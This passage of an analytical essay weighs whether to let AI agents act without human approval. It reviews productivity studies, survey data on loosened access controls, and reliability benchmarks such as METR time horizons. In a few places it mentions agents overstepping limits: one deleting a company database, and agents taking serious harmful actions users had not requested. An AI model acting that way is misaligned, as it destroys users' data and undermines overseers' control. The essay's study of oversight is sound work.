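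It is also hard to tell which products the paper opposes. Its introduction describes fully autonomous agents as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but its scale mentions only creating and running new code. Claude Code and Codex already qualify under the scale's wording, while an agent that writes code inside a well-isolated folder does not qualify under the introduction's. The scale also measures technical freedom better than decision authority. A hiring product that can only choose between "invite" and "decline" ranks low on it, even though the product decides whether someone gets an interview.

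Some supporters of full autonomy hope that it will help explain human intelligence. Others expect a future system with general, human-like abilities to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

Their historical example is a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing independent warning systems. Someone who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's summary has no independent evidence. The example supports human judgment where the person can check the facts independently, which takes time and access.

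Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) also suggests that useful oversight takes more than a click. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, its researchers describe three kinds of work: setting the agent's task, constraints and permissions beforehand; monitoring it as it runs; and afterwards auditing what it did. They consider all three necessary but find limits in each.

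Another reason to keep decisions with people is that they can be held responsible. Employees who make a bad decision can lose their jobs or go to jail, and Brandwine notes that agents don't fear either. Amazon addresses this by holding the person who deployed an agent responsible for any outage it causes, even if that person approved none of the steps. This may be enough for an outage, but it does less for a job applicant whom nobody considered, because naming a responsible manager afterwards doesn't give the applicant that consideration.

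Having a person review every decision can misplace responsibility for errors. The Next Web reports IBM's warning that relying on a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", which seems to mean that reviewers take the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want people and organizations to stay in control, but they do not equate control with approval. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* includes auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege among the ways to control AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, they expect such control to make up a growing share of people's work. Their position is compatible with an agent that takes many actions alone, if people design the limits and can enforce them.

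Keeping decisions with people reduces harm only if those people make better decisions than the agent would have, and if the delay does less harm than the errors they prevent would have. In one result published by Anthropic, among Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. If this pattern held generally, giving agents more autonomy would not always increase risk.

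The comparison is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also leave out how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode, and a model graded the harm. Better data could settle whether human approval reduces errors, but whether an applicant or a patient is owed a human decision is a moral question that would remain even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

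### Where the views meet and where they part

Supporters of each approach borrow from the others. Anthropic's customers use its automated check, but Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. An engineer at Gusto, a business-software company, still checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a health-technology company, must approve any message the agent sends to other people. Brandwine, who criticizes human approval, describes fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task.

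The named supporters also agree that people can choose how much authority an agent gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* explicitly treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. A company with a more capable model therefore doesn't have to remove a permission or an approval step, though keeping them may mean giving up more work that the agent could have done.

The remaining disagreement turns largely on these questions:

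- **Does the hand-over pay?** The case for granting authority early depends on large gains that approval would otherwise delay or prevent. If the gains are small, there is little reason to accept the added risk.
- **Are the models reliable enough?** Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes. An agent with a good average may still fail unpredictably, which would make its past record a poor basis for extending its authority.
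- **Do agents stay within their instructions?** If they do so even under pressure to finish a task, companies can leave more to the wording. If they don't, Crane's case for enforcement outside the model becomes stronger.
- **Can permissions contain the errors?** The answer depends on how much harm agents do with access that they need for their work, and on how many harmful decisions look like ordinary ones to the systems that receive them.
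- **Do people catch what the agent gets wrong?** Anthropic tested quick approvals of single commands. A doctor or recruiter with more time and independent information might do better, or might come to trust the product just as readily.

Who should be held responsible for the harm is partly a legal question. *Governing AI Agents* lists liability as a contested issue because no settled framework divides responsibility between the companies that build an agent and those that use it.

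## Whether the hand-over pays, and what pushes companies toward it

Companies face pressure to give agents more authority even where nobody has shown that it pays. The pressure comes from sellers and competitors, and from executives who want smaller teams or faster work. The returns are easiest to study in programming, because companies keep a record of every change to their code. Programmers with AI tools produce more code, but the increase in finished software is smaller. Few studies separate the benefit of having the tools from the benefit of letting them act without approval.

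### Where the pressure comes from

Sellers earn more when customers hand over longer tasks. Developers of language models commonly charge businesses by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, and an agent that works alone for an hour processes far more text than an assistant that answers one question. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that spending on Claude Code at an unnamed software company rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Sellers also advertise their agents' ability to work alone, as Anthropic did with its story of the Nuro engineer whose agent worked overnight.

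Amazon uses language models, sells access to them through its cloud business, and owns part of Anthropic. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's higher valuation made up nearly half of the profits in a recent Amazon earnings report. Amazon also has its own programming assistant, Kiro. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors’, memo shows* describes a memo that steered engineers away from other companies' tools. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon later gave them Claude Code and Codex too, but through its own cloud service. Heavy use by its own staff therefore helps Amazon show demand for what it sells.

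Buyers hope to save labor. Shopify's chief executive told staff in 2025 to show that AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone for it, according to a CNBC report that He and colleagues cite. Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Such policies make it attractive to give an agent authority, though they don't require it. If a clerk still has to approve every refund, the shop saves only part of the clerk's time, so a manager who has promised a smaller team has a reason to drop the approval.

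Managers also set targets for AI use. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards in 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. The target covered AI use for coding in general, according to TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, so a developer could meet it without giving an agent any authority.

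The leaderboards created a different incentive, because the easiest way to use many tokens is to keep agents running. Some employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were automating unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Those colleagues used MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents that can sort e-mail, post in Slack and start code releases. Amazon said that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed that managers were watching them anyway (Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*). Nobody has published how many employees did this, or whether any of the unnecessary agents could release code. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel (*Amazon shuts down internal AI usage leaderboard*), but this report needs confirmation.

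At Meta, an employee created the leaderboard, which ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. Meta took it down after press coverage, but its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy spending on tokens. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people will use a resource more if their employer rewards them for it. He also thinks most people won't change how they work without some incentive, so a usage target can be a reasonable way to start. The target becomes a poor one when employees can reach it without doing anything useful.

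Fear of competitors adds to this. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), Chris Hughes of the security firm Resilient Cyber says that businesses feel they have to keep pace with competitors that are adopting agents. This is one adviser's impression, in a report by a company that sells access controls. It is still plausible, and a company can feel such pressure without proof that its rivals' agents pay.

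Finally, approval slows the work, and the delay grows as agents produce more. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. The company responded by sending more changes through automated review and, late in the study, automatic approval.

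### The survey on loosened controls

Delinea announced in a press release that 90% of organizations pressure their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects (Delinea (2026)). The figure comes from a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, which the polling company Censuswide conducted for Delinea. All worked for organizations that already used or were piloting AI, so the result does not describe companies in general.

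The full report refers more specifically than the announcement to pressure to loosen access control so that AI-driven automation works. The 90% includes any degree of pressure. About 20% called the pressure strong, so some 70% reported weaker pressure. Delinea does not publish the question or the answer options. If one option was "a little pressure", a respondent might have chosen it because an engineer had complained about a slow access request.

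A security team can also refuse. Delinea asked what happens when security requirements conflict with business speed, and fewer than a third of respondents said their organizations consistently enforce the requirements. A quarter said theirs grant exceptions case by case, which may be sensible. Another quarter said theirs switch controls off temporarily or grant standing access, which stays on whether or not a task needs it, and about 11% said people bypass the controls. So roughly a third described controls being weakened or bypassed, which is serious but far from 90%.

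Many respondents accept this risk knowingly. In the same survey, 73% agreed that standing access for agents and other programs increases risk, and 74% said they need it to keep systems running as expected. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least 47% agreed with both statements. 25% named performance or reliability as the biggest barrier to reducing standing access, while 18% named the business's expectations of speed. These engineers may worry more about an agent stopping halfway through a job than about pressure to work quickly.

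Some of the pressure on security teams may be justified. Access controls caused moderate or high friction in deploying agents for 74% of respondents, and 34% reported delayed releases or AI projects. Delinea has an interest in these answers too, since it sells a replacement for older controls. But a control that takes a week to grant an agent read-only access does hold up work, and people who face that delay may well ask for more access than they need to avoid having to ask again.

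### What companies have gained

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Of respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they had moved beyond pilots and were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had any positive effect on their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

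The two figures cover different groups, so comparing them does not show that agents spread without improving earnings. Large organizations make up about 36% of respondents, and the share of smaller ones scaling agents stayed at 22%, so the 13-point increase among large organizations amounts to less than 5 points of the whole sample. Even if a third of these newcomers had started to see an effect on earnings, the overall share would have risen by less than two points, too little for a survey of this size to detect. The 37% is also a share of organizations, not an amount of money, so it would not change if a company doubled its gain.

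About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant. They were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. This group has only 92 respondents, and successful companies may have more money to spend on all of these things. Still, the organizations that report the largest gains do not seem to have achieved them by dropping human checks everywhere.

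The strongest evidence of a lasting gain at one company comes from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

Other changes at the company could have contributed to this increase. The researchers therefore compared how much each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two alternative methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant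 at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with experience.

The developers do not seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He et al. describe the merged share as essentially flat.

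Token spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but $856 a month pays for less than nine hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The tools could therefore be worth their price even if the true gain is well below the main estimate.

Conditions at the company were unusually favorable for AI, with unlimited use of the tools and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The paper therefore treats its results as an upper bound. A bank whose main systems are decades old would probably gain less.

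The study also bears on authority, because the company handed over much of its reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers count this shift as part of the effect of AI, so their estimate cannot show how much output would have grown if people had kept reviewing 89% of pull requests. A company would need to know that before giving up human review.

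### From code to finished software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software for customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. It compared three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

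Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The total gain reached 140% with agents working alongside the developer and 180% with agents working alone. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that others can use) rose by only 30%.

The researchers explain the difference by the human work that remains. Someone has to review the changes, test the product and decide when it is ready, and more code does little good if this work doesn't speed up too. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. For a single stage at which code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight, it gives

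output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to only about 1.21, and even unlimited code could not raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows why a company that has automated writing code may next want to automate reviewing it.

The result for releases does not show what would happen if a company let agents release software. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% comes from the other two kinds of tool, which raised releases by about 10% and 20%. The study is still good evidence that writing more code has limited value by itself.

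Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data do not cover software that companies build for their own use, where many agents work.

### Whether companies have replaced staff

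Fewer companies have cut staff because of AI than expected to. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce total staff over the following year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years (Tinkoff et al.). Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year.

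The gap may mean that agents could do less of the work than managers had hoped, or that companies used the time saved to do more. The survey doesn't identify companies that replaced employees and later hired people back, so it cannot show how often cuts were mistakes. Its questions are also about AI in general, and a company can cut staff because chat assistants make employees faster, without giving a product any authority.

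Claims about individual workers' productivity can far exceed anything researchers have measured across a company. Bosworth said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became 5 to 10 times more productive. That may be true of one exceptional engineer, but Roytburg reports no measurement to support it. He and his colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Even that figure may overstate AI's effect, since people probably use AI more in weeks when they have more code to write.

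### What the figures leave out

Counts of pull requests and releases leave out much of the effort of checking. A team can produce the same count with careful review or with none, and skipping review seems to save effort until something breaks. In popular public projects, 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organizations, the human review rate is typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for most of it.

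Rare large losses are even harder to measure. Suppose an agent saves a company $2,000 a month but has a 1-in-200 chance each month of causing a loss of $1 million, perhaps by deleting a database as PocketOS's agent did. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, so on average the company is $3,000 a month worse off. Yet about 94% of such companies would get through the first year without the loss and could truthfully report that the agent had saved them money.

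To find out whether autonomy itself pays, a company would have to vary the authority and keep everything else the same. The earlier calculation compared the cost of a reviewer's time, *t*, with the loss that the review prevents, *p* × *c* × *L*. If *d* is the value of finishing sooner, dropping the approval pays when

*t* + *d* > *p* × *c* × *L*

He and colleagues measured part of the delay, but none of these studies measured how often agents took harmful actions, how many of those actions reviewers caught, or how much those actions cost.

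A shop could estimate most of the savings and losses from letting an agent pay refunds by choosing at random which claims under $50 the agent pays at once and which wait for a clerk. It would have to keep the model and its permissions the same for both groups and record the time spent on checking and repairs for several months afterwards. A software company could do the same with low-risk changes. Estimating the risk of rare losses would take far more data than one company has. Ruling out a monthly risk as high as 1 in 200, with 95% confidence, takes about 600 months of operation without such a loss. Fifty similar companies could supply that in a year if they agreed to report their failures as well as their savings.

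## Whether the models are reliable enough for the role

Whether a company can safely remove an approval step depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. Developers usually report an average score, the share of test tasks the agent completed. Even a high average, such as 95%, doesn't show how errors add up over a long task, or whether the agent would get the same cases right if it tried them again.

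### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step spoils the result. (In the earlier calculations *p* was the probability of harm; here it is a success rate.) If the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the whole task succeeds with probability

*p*ⁿ

At 99% per step, an agent completes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time.

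| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Real steps are rarely independent. Errors often cluster in difficult tasks, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If an agent never fails a step in half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps in the other half, it still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 68% of its 50-step tasks. Errors can also cause more errors. If an agent opens the wrong customer's order at the second step, everything it does afterwards may be wrong. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on training agents for customer service, warns that small early deviations in a conversation can set off errors from which the agent cannot recover.

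If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.2%, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%. Self-correction only helps with mistakes that the agent can both notice and undo. A failed connection produces an error message, but a refund of $90 instead of $19 may look like any other refund. An agent that notices it has deleted a database can't restore it without a backup.

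### Success on every attempt

A single run can't distinguish an agent that has mastered a task from one that got lucky. Researchers therefore repeat each task and count it as a success only if all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business software, estimates its success on all *k* attempts as

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

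where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The result is the chance that *k* runs picked at random were all successful. With four successes in five runs, for example, it is 6/10, or 60%, for two attempts and zero for five. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks.

Two agents can both average 80% and differ in consistency. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If a task counts as solved only when all eight attempts succeed, the first agent still scores 80%, but the second scores 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Some benchmarks instead count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and by that measure the second agent scores nearly 100%. *BC-Bench* omits this measure because it rewards eventual success after retries, which doesn't match how the benchmark's intended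 users work. The measure is also unsuitable for tasks like paying refunds, since a shop can't pay a refund eight times and keep the best result.

A customer who makes one claim has a 20% chance of a wrong answer from either agent. But the shop can test the first agent, find out which kinds of claim it gets wrong, and send those to a clerk. That wouldn't work with the second agent, because it could get any kind of claim wrong. The first agent's errors may be less fair, however. If it always misreads claims from people who write poor English, those customers will lose even if they ask again.

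Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR tracks how well models do on software tasks, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What repeated tests have found

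The most thorough test of repeated performance comes from Princeton University. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used two benchmarks to compare 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One is a set of 165 questions from GAIA that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and an agent passes only if the company's database ends up in the correct state, for instance with the right flight changed.

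The researchers ran each task five times. Where possible, they also set the models' temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from how a model chooses each word. Results still varied, because small rounding differences in the computers that run a model can change its output. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another.

Agents were more consistent from run to run in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. For a refund agent, the order can matter as much as the choice, since checking a customer's identity after paying is of little use. Newer models broke the customer-service rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

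The consistency score for each task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent therefore scores 1 whether it succeeds every time or fails every time, but only 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that some smaller models fail the hard tasks every time.

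The customer-service results also rest on only 26 tasks. Earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team dropped them. Accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining tasks, so the original averages partly reflected mistakes in the test. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't seem to explain the varying results.

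Other tests show that a model can score well on average and still be inconsistent. In *LOGIGEN*, a model the researchers had trained solved 81.6% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt, but only 56.1% on all four of four attempts. If failure had been equally likely on every task, the second figure would have been about 44%, so some of the model's errors recur in the same tasks and some do not. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency as the ratio of the second score to the first, which is 69% for the *LOGIGEN* model. That model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may well do better.

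*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which includes newer models, tests agents on analyses with several stages and counts a task as correct only if every decision in it is right. It groups the tasks as "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of its 48 "go" tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, solved each "stop" task either every time or never. In one of the three groups, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they solved in all three attempts, and the best agent solved only 11% of the tasks all three times. The newest models can therefore be consistent on one kind of decision and fail repeatedly on another.

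*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated 100 customer complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride services, five times each, with three models. The scores varied little between runs, but this doesn't necessarily mean the models handled each complaint consistently, because an average over many complaints can stay steady while individual answers change. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each of 100 cases right would score between 76% and 84% in most runs, even though any customer could get a different answer the second time.

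A company also needs an agent to handle different cases of the same task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested this on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage internal requests. It counted a type of task as solved only if the agent completed ten different examples of it. With each of four models, an agent that used ready-made tools completed at least one of the ten examples in 33–55% of task types, but it never completed all ten.

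An agent that worked through the command line did much better on some jobs. It completed all ten examples for 69% of the types of catalog request and 55% of the types of form-creation task. It never completed all ten when it had to read or calculate a displayed value. A company could use results like these to decide which kinds of request to hand over. It would still have to test the agent on its own requests, since even with catalog requests, the agent failed at least once in 31% of the types.

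### Whether the same case gets the same answer

Customers describe the same problem in different ways, and a fair decision shouldn't depend on their wording. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning but added typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They then compared the agents' success on the rewritten tasks with their success on the originals.

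Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so it tends to take the same action even if it reads a request slightly differently. On an open-ended question, a different reading can send the agent to different websites and change the steps that follow.

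The team also changed the form of the data, for instance by reordering bullet points, renaming database fields or writing dates in another format. Most models handled these changes well. This is good news for a company that updates its software, although the researchers note that they tested only some of the changes an agent would encounter in practice.

Most models also coped well with technical faults, but that test was rather gentle. The researchers made 20% of calls to outside systems fail at first. In the procedure they published, the program around the agent can retry a failed call up to three times, and each retry is more likely to succeed, so the agent would have to handle failures in only about 2% of calls.

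These results only partly show whether the models are reliable enough to make decisions about people. τ-bench tests whether a model carries out a written policy correctly, and the right answer is known. A recruiter's decision may have no agreed right answer, but a company can still check whether the product's decisions change for no good reason. It could submit each application twice, with the paragraphs reordered or the experience reworded the second time, and count how often "invite" becomes "decline". An applicant has reason to object to such a change even if both decisions are defensible.

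The comparison also depends on how consistent people are. Rabanser and colleagues report that people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly, but this is again an average. To compare an agent fairly with a clerk, a company would have to give clerks some claims a second time, a few weeks later, and count how often their decisions changed. If clerks reversed 10% of their own decisions, an agent that reversed 5% would be an improvement.

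### Whether the agent's confidence can help

An unreliable agent would be much easier to use if it could flag the answers that were likely to be wrong. A shop could then send those claims to a clerk and let the agent settle the rest.

To choose which claims to send to the clerk, the shop needs the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, a property researchers call discrimination. An agent can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate, and still lack this property. For example, if it is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its confidence doesn't help the shop choose because it is the same for every claim.

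Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, and a clerk has time to check the 300 answers the agent is least confident about. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, those 300 answers contain about 60 of the errors, and about 20% of the other 700 are wrong. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the clerk would see all 200 errors.

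Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better calibrated, but every agent was still overconfident on the customer-service tasks. On those tasks, recent models' ratings have become better at distinguishing successes from failures, but for most of the 15 models they were no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did moderately well.

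On GAIA, most models could identify some of their own failures, but newer models were not noticeably better at this than older ones, and a few of the newest were worse. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, which wastes a reviewer's time but is safer than overconfidence.

The customer-service results are less certain than those for GAIA because there are only 26 tasks, so a good agent produces few failures against which to check its confidence. Instead of asking a model to rate itself, a company could train a separate program to predict errors from past cases, but it would need many cases in which someone had checked the answer. A shop whose clerks have reviewed refunds for a year may have enough of these cases, but a company that went straight to unreviewed refunds would not.

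### How long a task agents can complete

METR's measurements are probably the best-known evidence of fast progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

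For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its tracker in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the trade site Blockchain News, but this figure needs confirmation. An agent that could complete two-day programming tasks half the time would therefore be limited to tasks of about three hours if it had to succeed four times out of five. Even 80% is far too low for many roles. In a January 2026 post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

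METR also warns against taking the figures too literally:

- It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, and even shorter horizons have wide margins. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- The choice of tasks matters. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.
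- The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- The people in the comparison often had little background knowledge of the task, like a new employee, so an experienced member of staff might be faster.
- The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR fits one curve to all the results, so better performance on long tasks can even lower the 80% figure.

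METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, almost free of errors, to measure one. Its curve gives a rough idea of what such a horizon might be. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the horizon at success rate *r* is

*h*ᵣ = *h*₅₀ × (*h*₈₀ / *h*₅₀)^(ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) / ln 4)

Given a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes. This estimate shouldn't be used for planning, because the curve is a poor guide to tasks that short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. But the calculation shows how much shorter tasks may have to be when a role allows one error in a hundred instead of one in two.

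A task's price doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to whether an agent can do it either. The METR post mentions an OpenAI finding from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, that a job's price was unrelated to the model's success. A company therefore can't assume that lower-priced jobs are safer to hand over.

### Whether progress will close the gap

People who want to grant authority early can reply that all these results will soon be out of date. METR reports that the 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete at those success rates, have grown at a very similar pace, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the tasks models can complete reliably will remain shorter than those they can complete only some of the time, but their length will grow about as fast.

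The curve gives a rough idea of the delay. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. If that trend continues and the curve keeps its shape, the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours about nine or ten months after the 50% horizon did. The 99% horizon would take about two and a half years, and the 99.9% horizon about 16 months more.

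The trend looks fairly solid for METR's kind of task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Rabanser and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved only slightly on their overall score, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. They see reliability as a separate problem that developers have to work on directly.

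The two findings are compatible because accuracy can rise with little gain in consistency, even while each task is on its way to becoming reliable. Suppose a task goes from no successes in five runs to three, and later to five. The first change raises its accuracy from 0% to 60% but lowers its consistency score from 1 to 0.04. The second raises both. A benchmark with many tasks in the middle of this process will show rising accuracy and little gain in consistency. The slow trend in consistency is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting barrier than it seems. This pattern doesn't explain why newer models are no better at identifying their failures on GAIA.

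The Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of their study, they point out that a straight-line projection of their results would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They also accept that unpredictable errors wouldn't matter if they were rare enough. In their judgment, however, agents acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. A shop that pays small refunds could tolerate far more errors.

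Evidence from real work gives another reason for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data OpenAI released about its internal use of AI to argue that the length of real research tasks its models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and Naam is a commentator arguing for a position. Still, his argument is consistent with METR's observation that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

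METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR's staff thought none of the tests the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Decisions about job applicants or benefit claims also call for judgment, so progress in programming may be a poor guide to when a model will be ready for them.

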